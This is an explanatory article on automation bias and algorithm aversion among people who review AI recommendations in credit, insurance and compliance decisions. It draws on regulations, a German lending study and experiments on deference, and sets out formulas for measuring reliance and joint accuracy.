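# Automation bias when AI tools assist credit, insurance and compliance decisions

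## Regulated decisions, AI tools and the people who sign them off

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking it oneself, even when other information contradicts it. It has become a practical concern in lending, insurance and compliance, where firms increasingly have an AI tool recommend a decision and a person make the final one and sign it off. That person, the reviewer, may be a loan officer, a doctor who assesses claims, or an analyst who decides whether a payment looks like money laundering. Lawyers and engineers say there is a "human in the loop" when someone must act before an automated output takes effect. Reviewers sometimes make the opposite error, giving a tool less weight than its accuracy deserves and disregarding sound recommendations.

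### One loan application

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of consumer lending in Germany, includes a case described by a bank adviser. A man close to retirement had accepted a severance offer. His pension would begin in ten months, and the severance pay was easily enough to support him and his partner until then. But in the bank's rating, he had no income. An application like this ordinarily goes through six steps.

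1. Data entry. The couple applies online or at a branch, where a front-desk adviser helps with the form. The fields are fixed, and one banker complained that automated applications leave no room for free text. The adviser can change the result here, by getting the figures right or by starting a manual process when the form does not fit the facts. Someone who applies online has no such help.
2. Score. The bank's software rates the couple on income, expenses and account history. It adds a score from a credit bureau, usually Schufa, which reflects such things as missed payments and the number of current loans. Nobody intervenes in the individual case at this point, although the bank's managers chose the rules beforehand.
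3. Recommendation. Those rules turn the figures into a traffic light. Green means that staff should generally approve the loan and red that they should reject it. Yellow means that the rules do not settle the case.
4. Review. A yellow light sends the file to a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and can decide largely independently of the system. A green or red light leaves the file at the front desk.
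5. Decision. The bank approves or refuses. In special circumstances its staff can depart from the light.
6. Notice. The lender tells the applicant the outcome. In the United States it has 30 days from a completed application to do so, under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule on equal credit opportunity, Regulation B. The decision has already fallen, but a stated reason gives the applicant something to contest.

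How much front-desk staff can do about a clear red light is uncertain. *Crediting Humans* describes staff who deviate from the recommendation or bypass the system altogether. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary from the Berlin institute that ran the project, says front-desk staff have no authority where the data are clear and can decide only in exceptional cases. On either account, the couple's chances depend heavily on whether the adviser recognises an unusual case early and takes it off the automated path. By the time someone signs off the decision, there may be little room left to change it.

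### What makes a decision regulated

Here, a decision is regulated if the law imposes at least one of four duties: to give reasons, to treat people equally, to keep records, or to have a qualified person decide.

American consumer lending has the first three of these. A lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to come from the factors in the score if a score produced the refusal, or from the factors the reviewer actually considered if a person did. If an application falls into a "gray band" and goes to a person for judgment, the reasons for refusing it must draw on both. The lender therefore has to know what the reviewer looked at. If the reviewer simply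 accepted the score, the lender has little to write about the human part of the decision.

The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires lenders to keep consumer applications for 25 months, along with any other recorded information used to evaluate them. But a lender that decides mechanically, using only the items entered into its system, may keep just those items. If the German couple had applied to such a lender and explained the severance pay on a paper form, the lender could lawfully have discarded the explanation.

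Lenders must treat applicants equally whether they rely on scores or human judgment. According to the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, scoring systems generally treat all applicants objectively, but unequal treatment "could conceivably occur" when a lender combines a score with individual discretion. In April 2026, the CFPB narrowed Regulation B by removing the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could break the law because of its unequal results (*12 CFR Part 1002*). Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that this kind of liability remains for many home mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and under some state laws.

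California's health insurance law is an example of the fourth duty. Existing state law, which the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) summarises, already allowed a licensed professional competent in the clinical issue to approve, change, delay or deny a request for treatment. Under the new act, according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, insurers may use AI tools in the review, but only a licensed physician or other health professional may determine whether a treatment is medically necessary.

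A typical compliance decision starts with an alert, when a monitoring system marks a transaction, customer or name match for review. An American bank that detects facts which may call for a suspicious activity report has 30 calendar days to file it, according to the federal rule on eCFR. The bank must then keep the report and its supporting documents for five years, the same period as in the 2011 edition on govinfo. An analyst who closes an alert as harmless also makes a decision, but sends nothing to the authorities. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the bank examiners' manual, refers banks to official guidance on how to document that decision.

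### Scores, matches and drafted text

Reviewers receive quite different things from the tools now in use, and the differences affect what they can check.

A scoring model turns an applicant's record into a number or a band, usually an estimate of how likely the applicant is to default. The reviewer sees this score, perhaps with a few factors that lowered it. One method in the CFPB's commentary for choosing those factors is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed and list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. Reviewers can use the list to decide which inputs to verify, but it leaves out any fact that was never an input to the model.

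A rule-based matcher compares a record with written conditions or a list and reports any hits. Examples include a program that checks customers' names against a sanctions list and a lender's rule that any bankruptcy means refusal. The reviewer sees a flag and, on a well-designed screen, the rule that triggered it. Rules are easier to question than scores because a layperson can read them. When no rule fires, the reviewer sees nothing and has to decide whether that means the file is clean.

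A language model reads documents and writes text, such as a summary, a list of concerns or a draft memo. The prototype in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), for corporate loans at Erste Bank, extracts rules from the bank's lending policies and checks loan files against them for exceptions, missing information and possible violations. This is a matcher's job, but a language model has to interpret both the rule and the file, so the reviewer has to check both interpretations. Insurers face the same difficulty in underwriting, the decision whether to insure (or lend to) an applicant and on what terms. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) describes a simple design in which one model reads the application and the guidebook and proposes the outcome. Such a model may miss a violation when the decisive fact is not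 stated directly and has to be derived, for instance from two figures on different pages.

Errors in AI-drafted prose are also hard to spot. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 investment memos on 30 companies and checked 77,272 financial claims in them against official filings. Depending on the agent, the filings contradicted only 1.17 to 1.77 per cent of the claims, but 37 to 41 per cent of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. The memos averaged about 54 claims each. If one of 54 claims is false, a reviewer who checks five at random has about a 9 per cent chance of finding it. If the errors were spread at random, roughly half the memos or more would have contained one. The errors therefore probably cluster somewhat, so a reviewer who finds one has reason to look for others. Reviewers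 of credit memos on private borrowers may have much less to check claims against than the public filings used here.

An AI product's role in lending can grow without anyone deciding that it should. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes a hypothetical bank that buys software to copy figures from financial statements into a standard format. The software starts to flag loan conditions that the borrower may breach, then drafts parts of the credit memo. In time the bank's risk ratings move with the software's output, although its credit policy hasn't changed. The scenario matters for regulation because the US banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, though Legal 500 stresses that other supervisory expectations may still apply.

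### Terms for following and departing from a tool

| Term | Meaning | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The tendency to follow an automated output in place of one's own checking, even when other information contradicts it | A loan officer approves on a green light although payslips in the file contradict the income on the form |
| Commission error | Acting on a wrong recommendation | The system recommends refusing the couple with the severance pay, and the officer refuses them |
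| Omission error | Missing a problem because the tool did not flag it | A policy checker lists no exceptions, and the officer overlooks that two loans together exceed the borrower's limit |
| Algorithm aversion | Giving a recommendation less weight than its accuracy deserves | After one bad loan, an officer disregards a model that still predicts default better than she does |
| Override | A human decision that departs from the tool's recommendation | An analyst approves a loan against a red light because the applicant owns property that the form left out |
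| Appropriate reliance | Following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong | An officer follows the score on sound recommendations and overrides it for the couple |

Automation bias describes how a reviewer reaches a decision, whereas commission and omission errors describe the outcome. A careful officer may check everything and still accept a wrong recommendation, while a careless one who accepts every recommendation will be right whenever the tool is. Agreeing with the tool therefore does not by itself show bias. An override is not good in itself either, and the most promising reason for one is soft information, which is knowledge about an applicant that is hard to record as data, such as the explanation of the severance pay. But a banker's dislike of an applicant's line of business can be mistaken for soft information.

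### Where people sit in consumer lending

Züger and colleagues studied who influences a German consumer loan and what strengthens or weakens that influence. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19. Ten of the interviewees worked for lending institutions, and the rest came from organisations such as debt counselling services, Schufa and the financial supervisor BaFin. The study covers loans of up to about one million euros.

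The researchers had expected one person facing one recommendation, but found several people involved at different points: managers who set the rules, IT staff who build them into the system, auditors who review them afterwards, and, closest to the individual case, the front-desk adviser and the risk analyst. The adviser influences the decision largely by entering the applicant's circumstances correctly. The analyst steps in when the system shows a yellow light, which marks a doubtful case. The researchers recommend this arrangement for other fields because the system doesn't have to fail before a person takes over. They use the term "special case handling role" for what staff do when they see that a case does not belong in the system at all. One interviewee recalled a home loan for parents on parental leave that went through only because a colleague said to do everything manually.

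These people's influence depends on more than their formal authority. An analyst who reassesses the finances independently has more influence than one who starts from the system's recommendation. Bonuses for lending volume encourage approval, while rewards for accurate forecasts encourage caution. Staff who fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the recommendation. Understanding the system also matters. In the interviews, staff who worked closely with the traffic light called it AI, but managers explained that it ran on simple rules, without machine learning. HIIG warns that employees who don't understand the system may accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

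The interviewees mostly valued human judgment, and one credit-risk expert insisted that "people make the decisions." These interviews are weak evidence that people do make them, since bankers have an obvious interest in thinking so, and the researchers did not measure how often staff overrode the system or how those loans performed. One adviser gave a less flattering account of human judgment, describing colleagues who turned down a customer he considered sound because another borrower in the same sector had once defaulted. The German findings also don't apply everywhere. Fintech Takes, a trade newsletter, contrasts commercial lending, where people still do meaningful work throughout, with products such as a $5,000 personal loan, where automation already plays a significant part.

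So the interviews show where a person could make a difference, but not whether a person who sees the AI's answer makes the decision better, makes it worse, or only makes it look supervised. Suppose a tool gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong. A reviewer who always agrees with it signs off all 100 errors. Two other reviewers each override it 80 times, and the bank's log shows the same number of overrides for both. The one who is right in 50 of those cases reduces the errors to 80, while the one who is right in only 20 increases them to 140.

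## Why reviewers defer to a recommendation

Reviewers who approve a wrong recommendation could often have caught the error, for example by checking a payslip in the file or finding a second loan one screen away. Five explanations recur in the research: checking takes effort, attention falls when a tool is usually right, overrides need a justification while agreement does not, responsibility feels shared with the machine, and the first number a person sees anchors their later judgment. All five can lead to the same wrong approval, but they predict different patterns of error, so experiments can partly separate them.

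### The flight experiment of 1999

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. Its founding experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA from the same research group, describes a study of this design in detail. Eighty undergraduates flew eight short simulated trials at a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions on what to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always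 right.

On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed the recommendation an average of 3.92 times out of six, a commission error rate of 65 per cent. Nearly a quarter of them followed it every time, and only one never did.

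Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the findings as cause for alarm about modern cockpits, but the overall scores are less alarming. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The aid caused errors that rarely occurred otherwise, but it still did more good than harm, counting all events equally. That benefit would matter little if the missed events were the serious ones. The participants were also students earning course credit and steering with one hand during the task, so the same rates should not be expected in a bank.

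The students who followed the aid when the instruments disagreed may have seen the gauge and trusted the computer more, or they may never have looked. Skitka's group tested this in a paper exercise with 70 other students. In the exercise, a computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges pointed to engine 2, and the students were told how reliable each source was. When they could see both sources, they generally chose the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that commission errors come mainly from a failure to check. This evidence is indirect, because the paper exercise had no joystick or time pressure, but it suggests that a loan officer who approves on a green light despite contradictory payslips has probably not compared the two.

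### Effort and attention

If people fail to check because checking is work, they should defer more when disagreeing takes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested this on 2,784 online workers in *Bias in the Loop* (2025). Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure attributed on screen to an AI, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, which let them control the errors. Half of the workers could reject a figure with one click, while the others also had to type in the correct value.

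Workers who had to type made fewer corrections and missed more errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this as evidence that mental shortcuts contribute to automation bias. But these workers also rejected fewer correct figures, which made them slightly more accurate overall, at 68 per cent against 66, though this difference disappeared in the regressions. The extra step seems to have made people less likely to object, whether or not the figure was wrong. A lender that adds a form to every override should therefore expect fewer overrides, both justified and unjustified.

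Effort only partly explains the results of this experiment. Workers caught 82 per cent of errors that involved a misspelt number and about 77 per cent of those where the figure came from the wrong cell, but only 31 per cent of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. People who can't tell that a recommendation is wrong will accept it however hard they try. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference, though at 75 pence it may have been too small to matter. Alberdi et al. (2009) had similarly argued that when an operator misses something an alerting tool didn't flag, the cause may lie in how people decide under uncertainty, even though "complacency" often looks like the natural explanation. They added that the cause can differ from one case to the next.

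The attention explanation predicts that people catch fewer of a tool's errors as it gets better, because checking so rarely finds one. Gsenger and Strle's review *Trust, Automation Bias and Aversion* (2021), which applies this research to credit scoring, reports that operators miss more failures in highly reliable systems than in less reliable ones, especially under a heavy workload. Beck and colleagues looked for a related effect by making the first three AI figures either all right or all wrong, but this had no effect on how workers treated the next seven. Three examples are a very short track record, though, and a claims doctor who has seen a tool get 500 files right has much better reason to check less carefully.

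### Can a better tool produce worse decisions?

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, turned the attention argument into a model. A recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good, and a share *p* of candidates are. A tool gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. The number *a* stands for the tool's precision. Good candidates' scores follow the density *a*·*s*^(*a*−1), which bunches them near 1, and weak candidates' scores follow the mirror image, *a*·(1−*s*)^(*a*−1). At *a* = 1 the two distributions are identical and the tool is useless. As *a* grows, the score comes close to settling the matter. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a candidate with score *s* is good is

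P = *p*·*s*^(*a*−1) / [*p*·*s*^(*a*−1) + (1−*p*)·(1−*s*)^(*a*−1)].

The recruiter can follow the score and be right with probability P or 1−P, whichever is larger, or she can study the file. A right decision is worth 1, and the effort of studying subtracts *C*, which is less than one half. Dell'Acqua assumes that a recruiter who studies the file always gets the answer right, so this option is worth 1−*C*. Studying is the better choice only if P lies between *C* and 1−*C*. A more precise tool pushes P towards 0 or 1, so more candidates fall outside that range and she studies fewer files.

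Suppose that half the candidates are good and that studying a file costs a tenth of what a right decision is worth. The formulas then give these results:

| Tool's accuracy on its own | Recommendations accepted unchecked | Wrong decisions by recruiter and tool together |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 51% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 84% | 0.9% |

The recruiter and the tool together do worse with the 85 per cent tool than with the 75 per cent tool, because the recruiter's effort falls by more than the better tool can make up for. Her behaviour is reasonable, since she is better off with the 85 per cent tool once the effort she saves is counted. The loss falls on whoever bears the extra mistakes, which in lending includes the applicant.

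The argument relies heavily on the assumption that checking always gives the right answer. Under this assumption, a recruiter with a useless tool checks everything and never errs, which is unrealistic for hiring or lending. Dell'Acqua acknowledges this and expects that with fallible checking, accuracy would still dip as tools improve but would end higher than it began. The assumption also excludes cases where the tool judges better than the person and more checking could make decisions worse.

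He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters hired through an online freelance platform. Each judged 44 résumés purely on the candidate's mathematical ability, for which he had real test results from an OECD survey of adult skills. He randomly gave each recruiter a perfect tool, a tool that was right about 85 per cent of the time, a tool that was right about 75 per cent of the time, or no tool, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. The first 12 résumés were for practice.

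The recruiters followed the better of the two imperfect tools 74 per cent of the time and the weaker one 53 per cent. Recruiters with no tool averaged 20 seconds on each résumé. Those with the better tool took about as long, and those with the weaker tool took about ten seconds longer. Any inattention among recruiters with the better tool was therefore no greater than among those working alone. The clearer finding is that recruiters stayed alert when they knew their tool was mediocre.

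The evidence that the better tool led to worse decisions is weak. Recruiters made about 74 per cent of decisions correctly with the better tool and 75 per cent with the weaker one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point measure that also counted their confidence, users of the weaker tool scored higher, with borderline statistical significance (p of about 0.05). Recruiters with the better tool would have scored about 85 per cent, some ten points more than they did, if they had accepted all its recommendations. Even recruiters who knew that their tool was right more than 99 per cent of the time overrode it in about 15 per cent of cases. The experiment supports the prediction about effort, but the largest losses in accuracy came from relying on the tool too little.

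### Having to justify an override

Reviewers may defer to a tool because a mistake is easier to excuse if they followed its recommendation than if they overrode it. If so, they would accept recommendations they privately doubt, and would do so more often where overriding one requires a written reason or a manager's approval. Gsenger and Strle give the example of predictive policing, where officers take the route the software recommends because they would otherwise have to justify leaving it. Some of the German bankers described in the previous section had similar worries about the consequences of a single bad loan.

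Reviewers with good information of their own will sometimes override a wrong recommendation despite such pressure. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of staff who screen calls to a child-welfare hotline. The staff needed a supervisor's approval to override the risk tool, yet they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was an incorrect estimate of the risk.

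### Sharing responsibility with the machine

A feeling of shared responsibility can lead reviewers to defer even when they don't fear blame. People who share a task tend to do less of it, and a reviewer may treat the tool as a colleague who has already done the checking. In Skitka's flight study, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission and commission errors, and the link was stronger for commission errors. This is a correlation, and students who had stopped checking may have been describing what they did.

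If sharing responsibility leads reviewers to defer, adding a second person may not help. Skitka's group compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both members were told to watch the instruments. The pairs made no fewer omission or commission errors. This result is a concern for banks and insurers that rely on a second signature, although the second student also had arithmetic problems to do and was not an independent checker.

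Telling people that they are accountable may not help much either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some airline pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and it may arise because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. Still, the study suggests that requiring reviewers to sign off on a decision won't by itself make them feel accountable for it.

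### Anchoring and the admissions experiment

People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to stay too close to it. This anchoring can affect even a diligent reviewer, who may read the whole file and still be pulled towards the tool's figure. Gsenger and Strle cite Eubanks's account of child-welfare caseworkers in Pennsylvania who moved their own risk estimates towards the model's, although they were free to differ. The caseworkers could have been anchored, or they could have reasonably believed that the model captured something they had missed. In laboratory work cited by Beck and colleagues, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found stronger anchoring when people had less time to decide.

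In the 2021–22 admissions round at a highly selective American university, Lee and colleagues scored 19,545 applications from 1 to 10 with two similarly accurate models trained on slightly different past data. The models gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants. For each applicant, admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. If the officers anchored on the score they saw, applicants shown with the more favourable score should have been more successful.

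Applicants were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher of the two scores, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nor did the effect grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened. The data exclude an effect much larger than one percentage point. Even one point would matter, because the university admitted only about 4 per cent of the applicants on whom the models disagreed, so it would raise their chances by about a quarter. Most of the gaps were also only one or two steps on the ten-step scale. The experiment is good evidence against a strong effect of the displayed score and weaker evidence against a modest one. It had no group of officers who saw no score, so it can't show how having a score affected their decisions.

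This setting differs from those where deference was strong. Skitka's participants received instructions from an aid on which button to press, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters received recommendations from AI tools on whether to interview someone. The admissions score was a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention. No cut-off turned it into a decision, so officers could ignore it without overriding anything. The officers were experienced, their institution expected them to use discretion, and they had letters of recommendation that the models lacked. Any of these differences might explain the result, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary them. They also note that officers may have given the score little weight, or may have taken it seriously but treated small differences in score as noise.

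Professional discretion alone doesn't guarantee this kind of independence. Lee and colleagues describe two studies of American courts with different results. In a randomised trial, Imai and colleagues found that giving judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. Stevenson and Doleac found that sentences in Virginia did vary with defendants' risk scores, although judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time. Independent decisions aren't necessarily more accurate, either. Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, so nobody can say whether the officers improved on the score by resisting it.

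### When to expect deference, and when aversion

How much reviewers defer probably depends a great deal on the form of the tool's output. Gsenger and Strle report that tools that recommend a specific action lead to more automation bias than tools that help people gather and analyse information. Deference is likely to be strongest when the tool names an action and the reviewer has to look elsewhere for evidence against it. Requiring an extra step from reviewers who disagree would probably strengthen it further.

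Some reviewers are also more likely to defer than others. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites earlier findings that less experienced doctors more readily changed a diagnosis when a support system disagreed, and that people who trust an automated system more than themselves tend to go along with it. Beck and colleagues found that workers with a favourable view of AI missed more of its errors. They surveyed fewer than half of their participants about their attitudes to AI, and they could not assign them at random, so the link may not be causal. *Stuck on Suggestions* also cites contradictory evidence on time pressure, which increased dependence on automation in one study and reduced it in another.

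People are more likely to turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it still outperforms humans (Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015, cited in Beck and colleagues). Experience in the job can have a similar effect. Dell'Acqua's more experienced recruiters were more willing to depart from either tool's recommendations, so they did better than the less experienced ones with the weaker tool but worse with the perfect one.

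*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a similar difference between cadets at the US military academy at West Point and the general public. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI, and could then change their answer. The rate of automation bias, meaning that someone gave up their own answer for wrong advice, was 9.0 per cent among the public and 3.9 per cent among the cadets. But both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, and the cadets did not seem any more willing than the public to accept correct advice.

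None of these experiments used loan officers, so applying them to a bank requires inference. At the German lender with the traffic lights, a new front-desk adviser would probably defer to a clear red light when the only way to disagree is to take the file off the automated path. A veteran risk analyst who has a yellow-light file and remembers the system's past mistakes is more likely to reject advice she should have taken.

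## How over-reliance and its cost are measured

A bank that suspects its new adviser of accepting too much of an AI tool's advice, or its veteran analyst of accepting too little, needs to know which recommendations were correct. In lending and compliance, that is often the hardest thing to find out. The bank will probably look first at how often each of them agrees with the tool, but agreement rates mean little without that information.

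### What an agreement rate leaves out

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that the same agreement rate can accompany very different levels of accuracy. If a tool is right in two thirds of cases and people follow it in two thirds of cases, the share of correct final decisions can range from one third, when every override falls on a sound recommendation, to 100%, when every override falls on an error.

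Some agreement with a tool would occur without it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed the randomised court trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, by Imai and colleagues mentioned in the previous section. The tool recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. Decisions matched the recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases when it was hidden and about 75.5 per cent when it was shown. Showing it therefore raised agreement by less than six percentage points, so the second figure alone could exaggerate how much the court relied on the tool.

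Many experiments measure reliance by asking people for an answer, showing them the advice, and then letting them revise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that a case cannot be used to measure reliance if the first answer matches the advice. Two measures use the remaining cases. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to the tool's answer, out of those where they began wrong and the tool was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep their answer, out of those where they began right and the tool was wrong. For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "weight of advice", or how far people move towards the tool's figure. A claims doctor who first estimates 20 days off work, sees a tool's estimate of 30 and settles on 25 has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. The weight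 does not measure whether 25 is closer to the truth than 20.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice. Few workplaces do this; a loan officer who sees the tool's traffic-light rating as soon as she opens the file, for example, has no first answer to record. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, add that people may anchor on their first answer, so asking for one can change the behaviour being measured.

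For that ordinary arrangement, Schoeffer and colleagues sort decisions into four groups, by whether the recommendation was correct and whether the person followed it. The decision is right only when the person follows a correct recommendation or overrides a wrong one. The count has to include cases in which the tool raised no flag, treating the absence of a flag as a recommendation to do nothing. Otherwise it leaves out omission errors.

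### The joint-accuracy formula

Let *p* now stand for the tool's accuracy, *a* for the share of its correct recommendations that the reviewer follows, and *c* for the share of its wrong recommendations that she corrects. The accuracy of reviewer and tool together is then

joint accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1−*p*)·*c*.

Without a reviewer, accuracy would be *p*. Review therefore improves on the tool alone only if *p*·*a* + (1−*p*)·*c* is greater than *p*, which rearranges to

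*c* > *p*·(1−*a*) / (1−*p*).

The top of the fraction is the damage the reviewer does by overriding sound recommendations, and the bottom is the stock of errors she has to work on. As the tool improves, the damage grows slightly and the stock shrinks quickly. For a reviewer who follows 98 per cent of correct recommendations, 10,000 cases look like this:

| Tool accuracy | Sound recommendations she overrides | Tool errors available to correct | Share she must correct to break even |
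|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 2,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 180 | 1,000 | 18% |
| 95% | 190 | 500 | 38% |
| 98% | 196 | 200 | 98% |
| 99% | 198 | 100 | 198% |

Suppose a reviewer wrongly overrides 2 per cent of a tool's sound recommendations. If the tool is 90 per cent accurate, she must correct more than 18 per cent of its errors to raise overall accuracy. If the tool is 99 per cent accurate, her review lowers accuracy even if she corrects every error. To raise it, she would have to wrongly override fewer than about one in 99 sound recommendations. In general, review raises accuracy when more than half of all overrides are right.

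The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, fits this formula. They asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from a language model that was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants who saw only the overall advice followed 67.8 per cent of the correct recommendations and overrode 43.8 per cent of the wrong ones. Their joint accuracy was 61.8 per cent, well below the model's own. At that rate of following correct advice, they would have needed to override about 97 per cent of the model's wrong recommendations to match its accuracy.

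Other participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with written explanations. They followed 77.4 per cent of the correct advice, and joint accuracy rose to 66.9 per cent, but they corrected only 35.4 per cent of the tool's errors. The differences in error correction across the experiment's four displays could be due to chance, so this may not be a real decline. There was no sign that the richer display helped people tell good advice from bad. They agreed with the tool more often, which raised their accuracy because the tool was usually right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two sources of loss: following the tool at the wrong overall rate, and failing to tell which cases to follow it in. A firm that tracks only final accuracy cannot separate them, and may conclude that its staff's judgment has improved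 when they are only following the tool more often.

Even leaving costs aside, the formula has two limits. It assumes a yes-or-no decision, in which overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one, but a claims handler who rejects a wrong payout figure can replace it with another wrong figure. It also treats *a* and *c* as fixed, although reviewers may check less as a tool improves. If a bank measures both with an old tool, it can't get a reliable answer for a new tool by changing only the accuracy figure.

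Even when a reviewer using the tool is more accurate than the tool, the reviewer might have done better alone. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) reserve "synergy" for joint decisions that are more accurate than either party's own. Their analysis shows that synergy depends on each party's ability to correct the other's errors, which overall accuracy doesn't measure. An analyst who struggles with the same files as the tool can add little, however good she is. In seven clinical case studies, they found a "dominance trap", in which a tool's large lead over its users made them correct it less often. They also found that synergy can occur despite some automation bias if people and the tool tend to fail on different cases.

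### When errors cost different amounts

So far every error has counted the same. In lending, a bad approval costs the lender part of the loan, while a wrongful refusal costs it the profit on a good customer and keeps the applicant from buying a home or a car. Because these losses differ, the threshold alone can't determine whether a reviewer is worth having.

Suppose a tool that is 90 per cent accurate makes 500 bad approvals and 500 wrongful refusals in 10,000 cases. A cautious reviewer turns down 150 of the bad approvals, but also refuses 180 sound applicants whom the tool would have approved. She has corrected 15 per cent of the tool's errors, less than the 18 per cent needed to offset the errors she added. Total errors rise from 1,000 to 1,030, with bad approvals falling to 350 and wrongful refusals rising to 680. Her work still reduces the total cost if a bad approval costs more than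 1.2 times as much as a wrongful refusal (180 divided by 150). A lender counting only its own money may easily put the ratio above 1.2, but someone who also counts the applicants' losses may not.

The choice of weights is partly a value judgment, so it is better to show how the result changes with the weights than to leave a single choice hidden in it. Imai (2024), in a lecture also called *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, does this for the Wisconsin bail data. He gives a weight of 1 to releasing someone who then offends or misses court, and varies the weight given to imposing cash bail unnecessarily. Human decisions are better than the tool's when unnecessary bail has a high weight, and over part of the range there isn't enough evidence to rank the two. Lenders could report their results in the same way.

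### Outcomes nobody sees

All these calculations need the number of wrong recommendations, and a lender can observe only some of them. If the German bank refuses the couple with the severance pay, it will never learn whether they would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the decisions themselves determine which outcomes can be observed. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that in consumer credit, a default can be observed only if the lender approved the loan and the applicant accepted its terms. Compliance has a similar gap. When an analyst closes an alert as harmless, the inquiry normally ends, and any laundering she missed stays hidden unless something else reveals it.

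The gap can be very wide. Suppose a tool recommends refusing 200 applicants, and staff refuse 170 of them but approve the other 30, of whom six default. The recommendation was correct for those six and wrong for the other 24. No one knows how many of the 170 would have defaulted, so anywhere from 3 to 88 per cent of the 200 recommendations may have been correct. The 30 are a poor guide to the 170, because staff presumably had reasons for approving them.

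The missing outcomes also distort how overrides are judged. If an officer approves a loan that the tool rated red, the borrower may default and reveal the mistake. If she refuses a loan that the tool rated green, the bank can't find out whether the borrower would have repaid. A bank that judges overrides by their visible results will therefore notice the mistakes of generous officers but miss those of strict ones.

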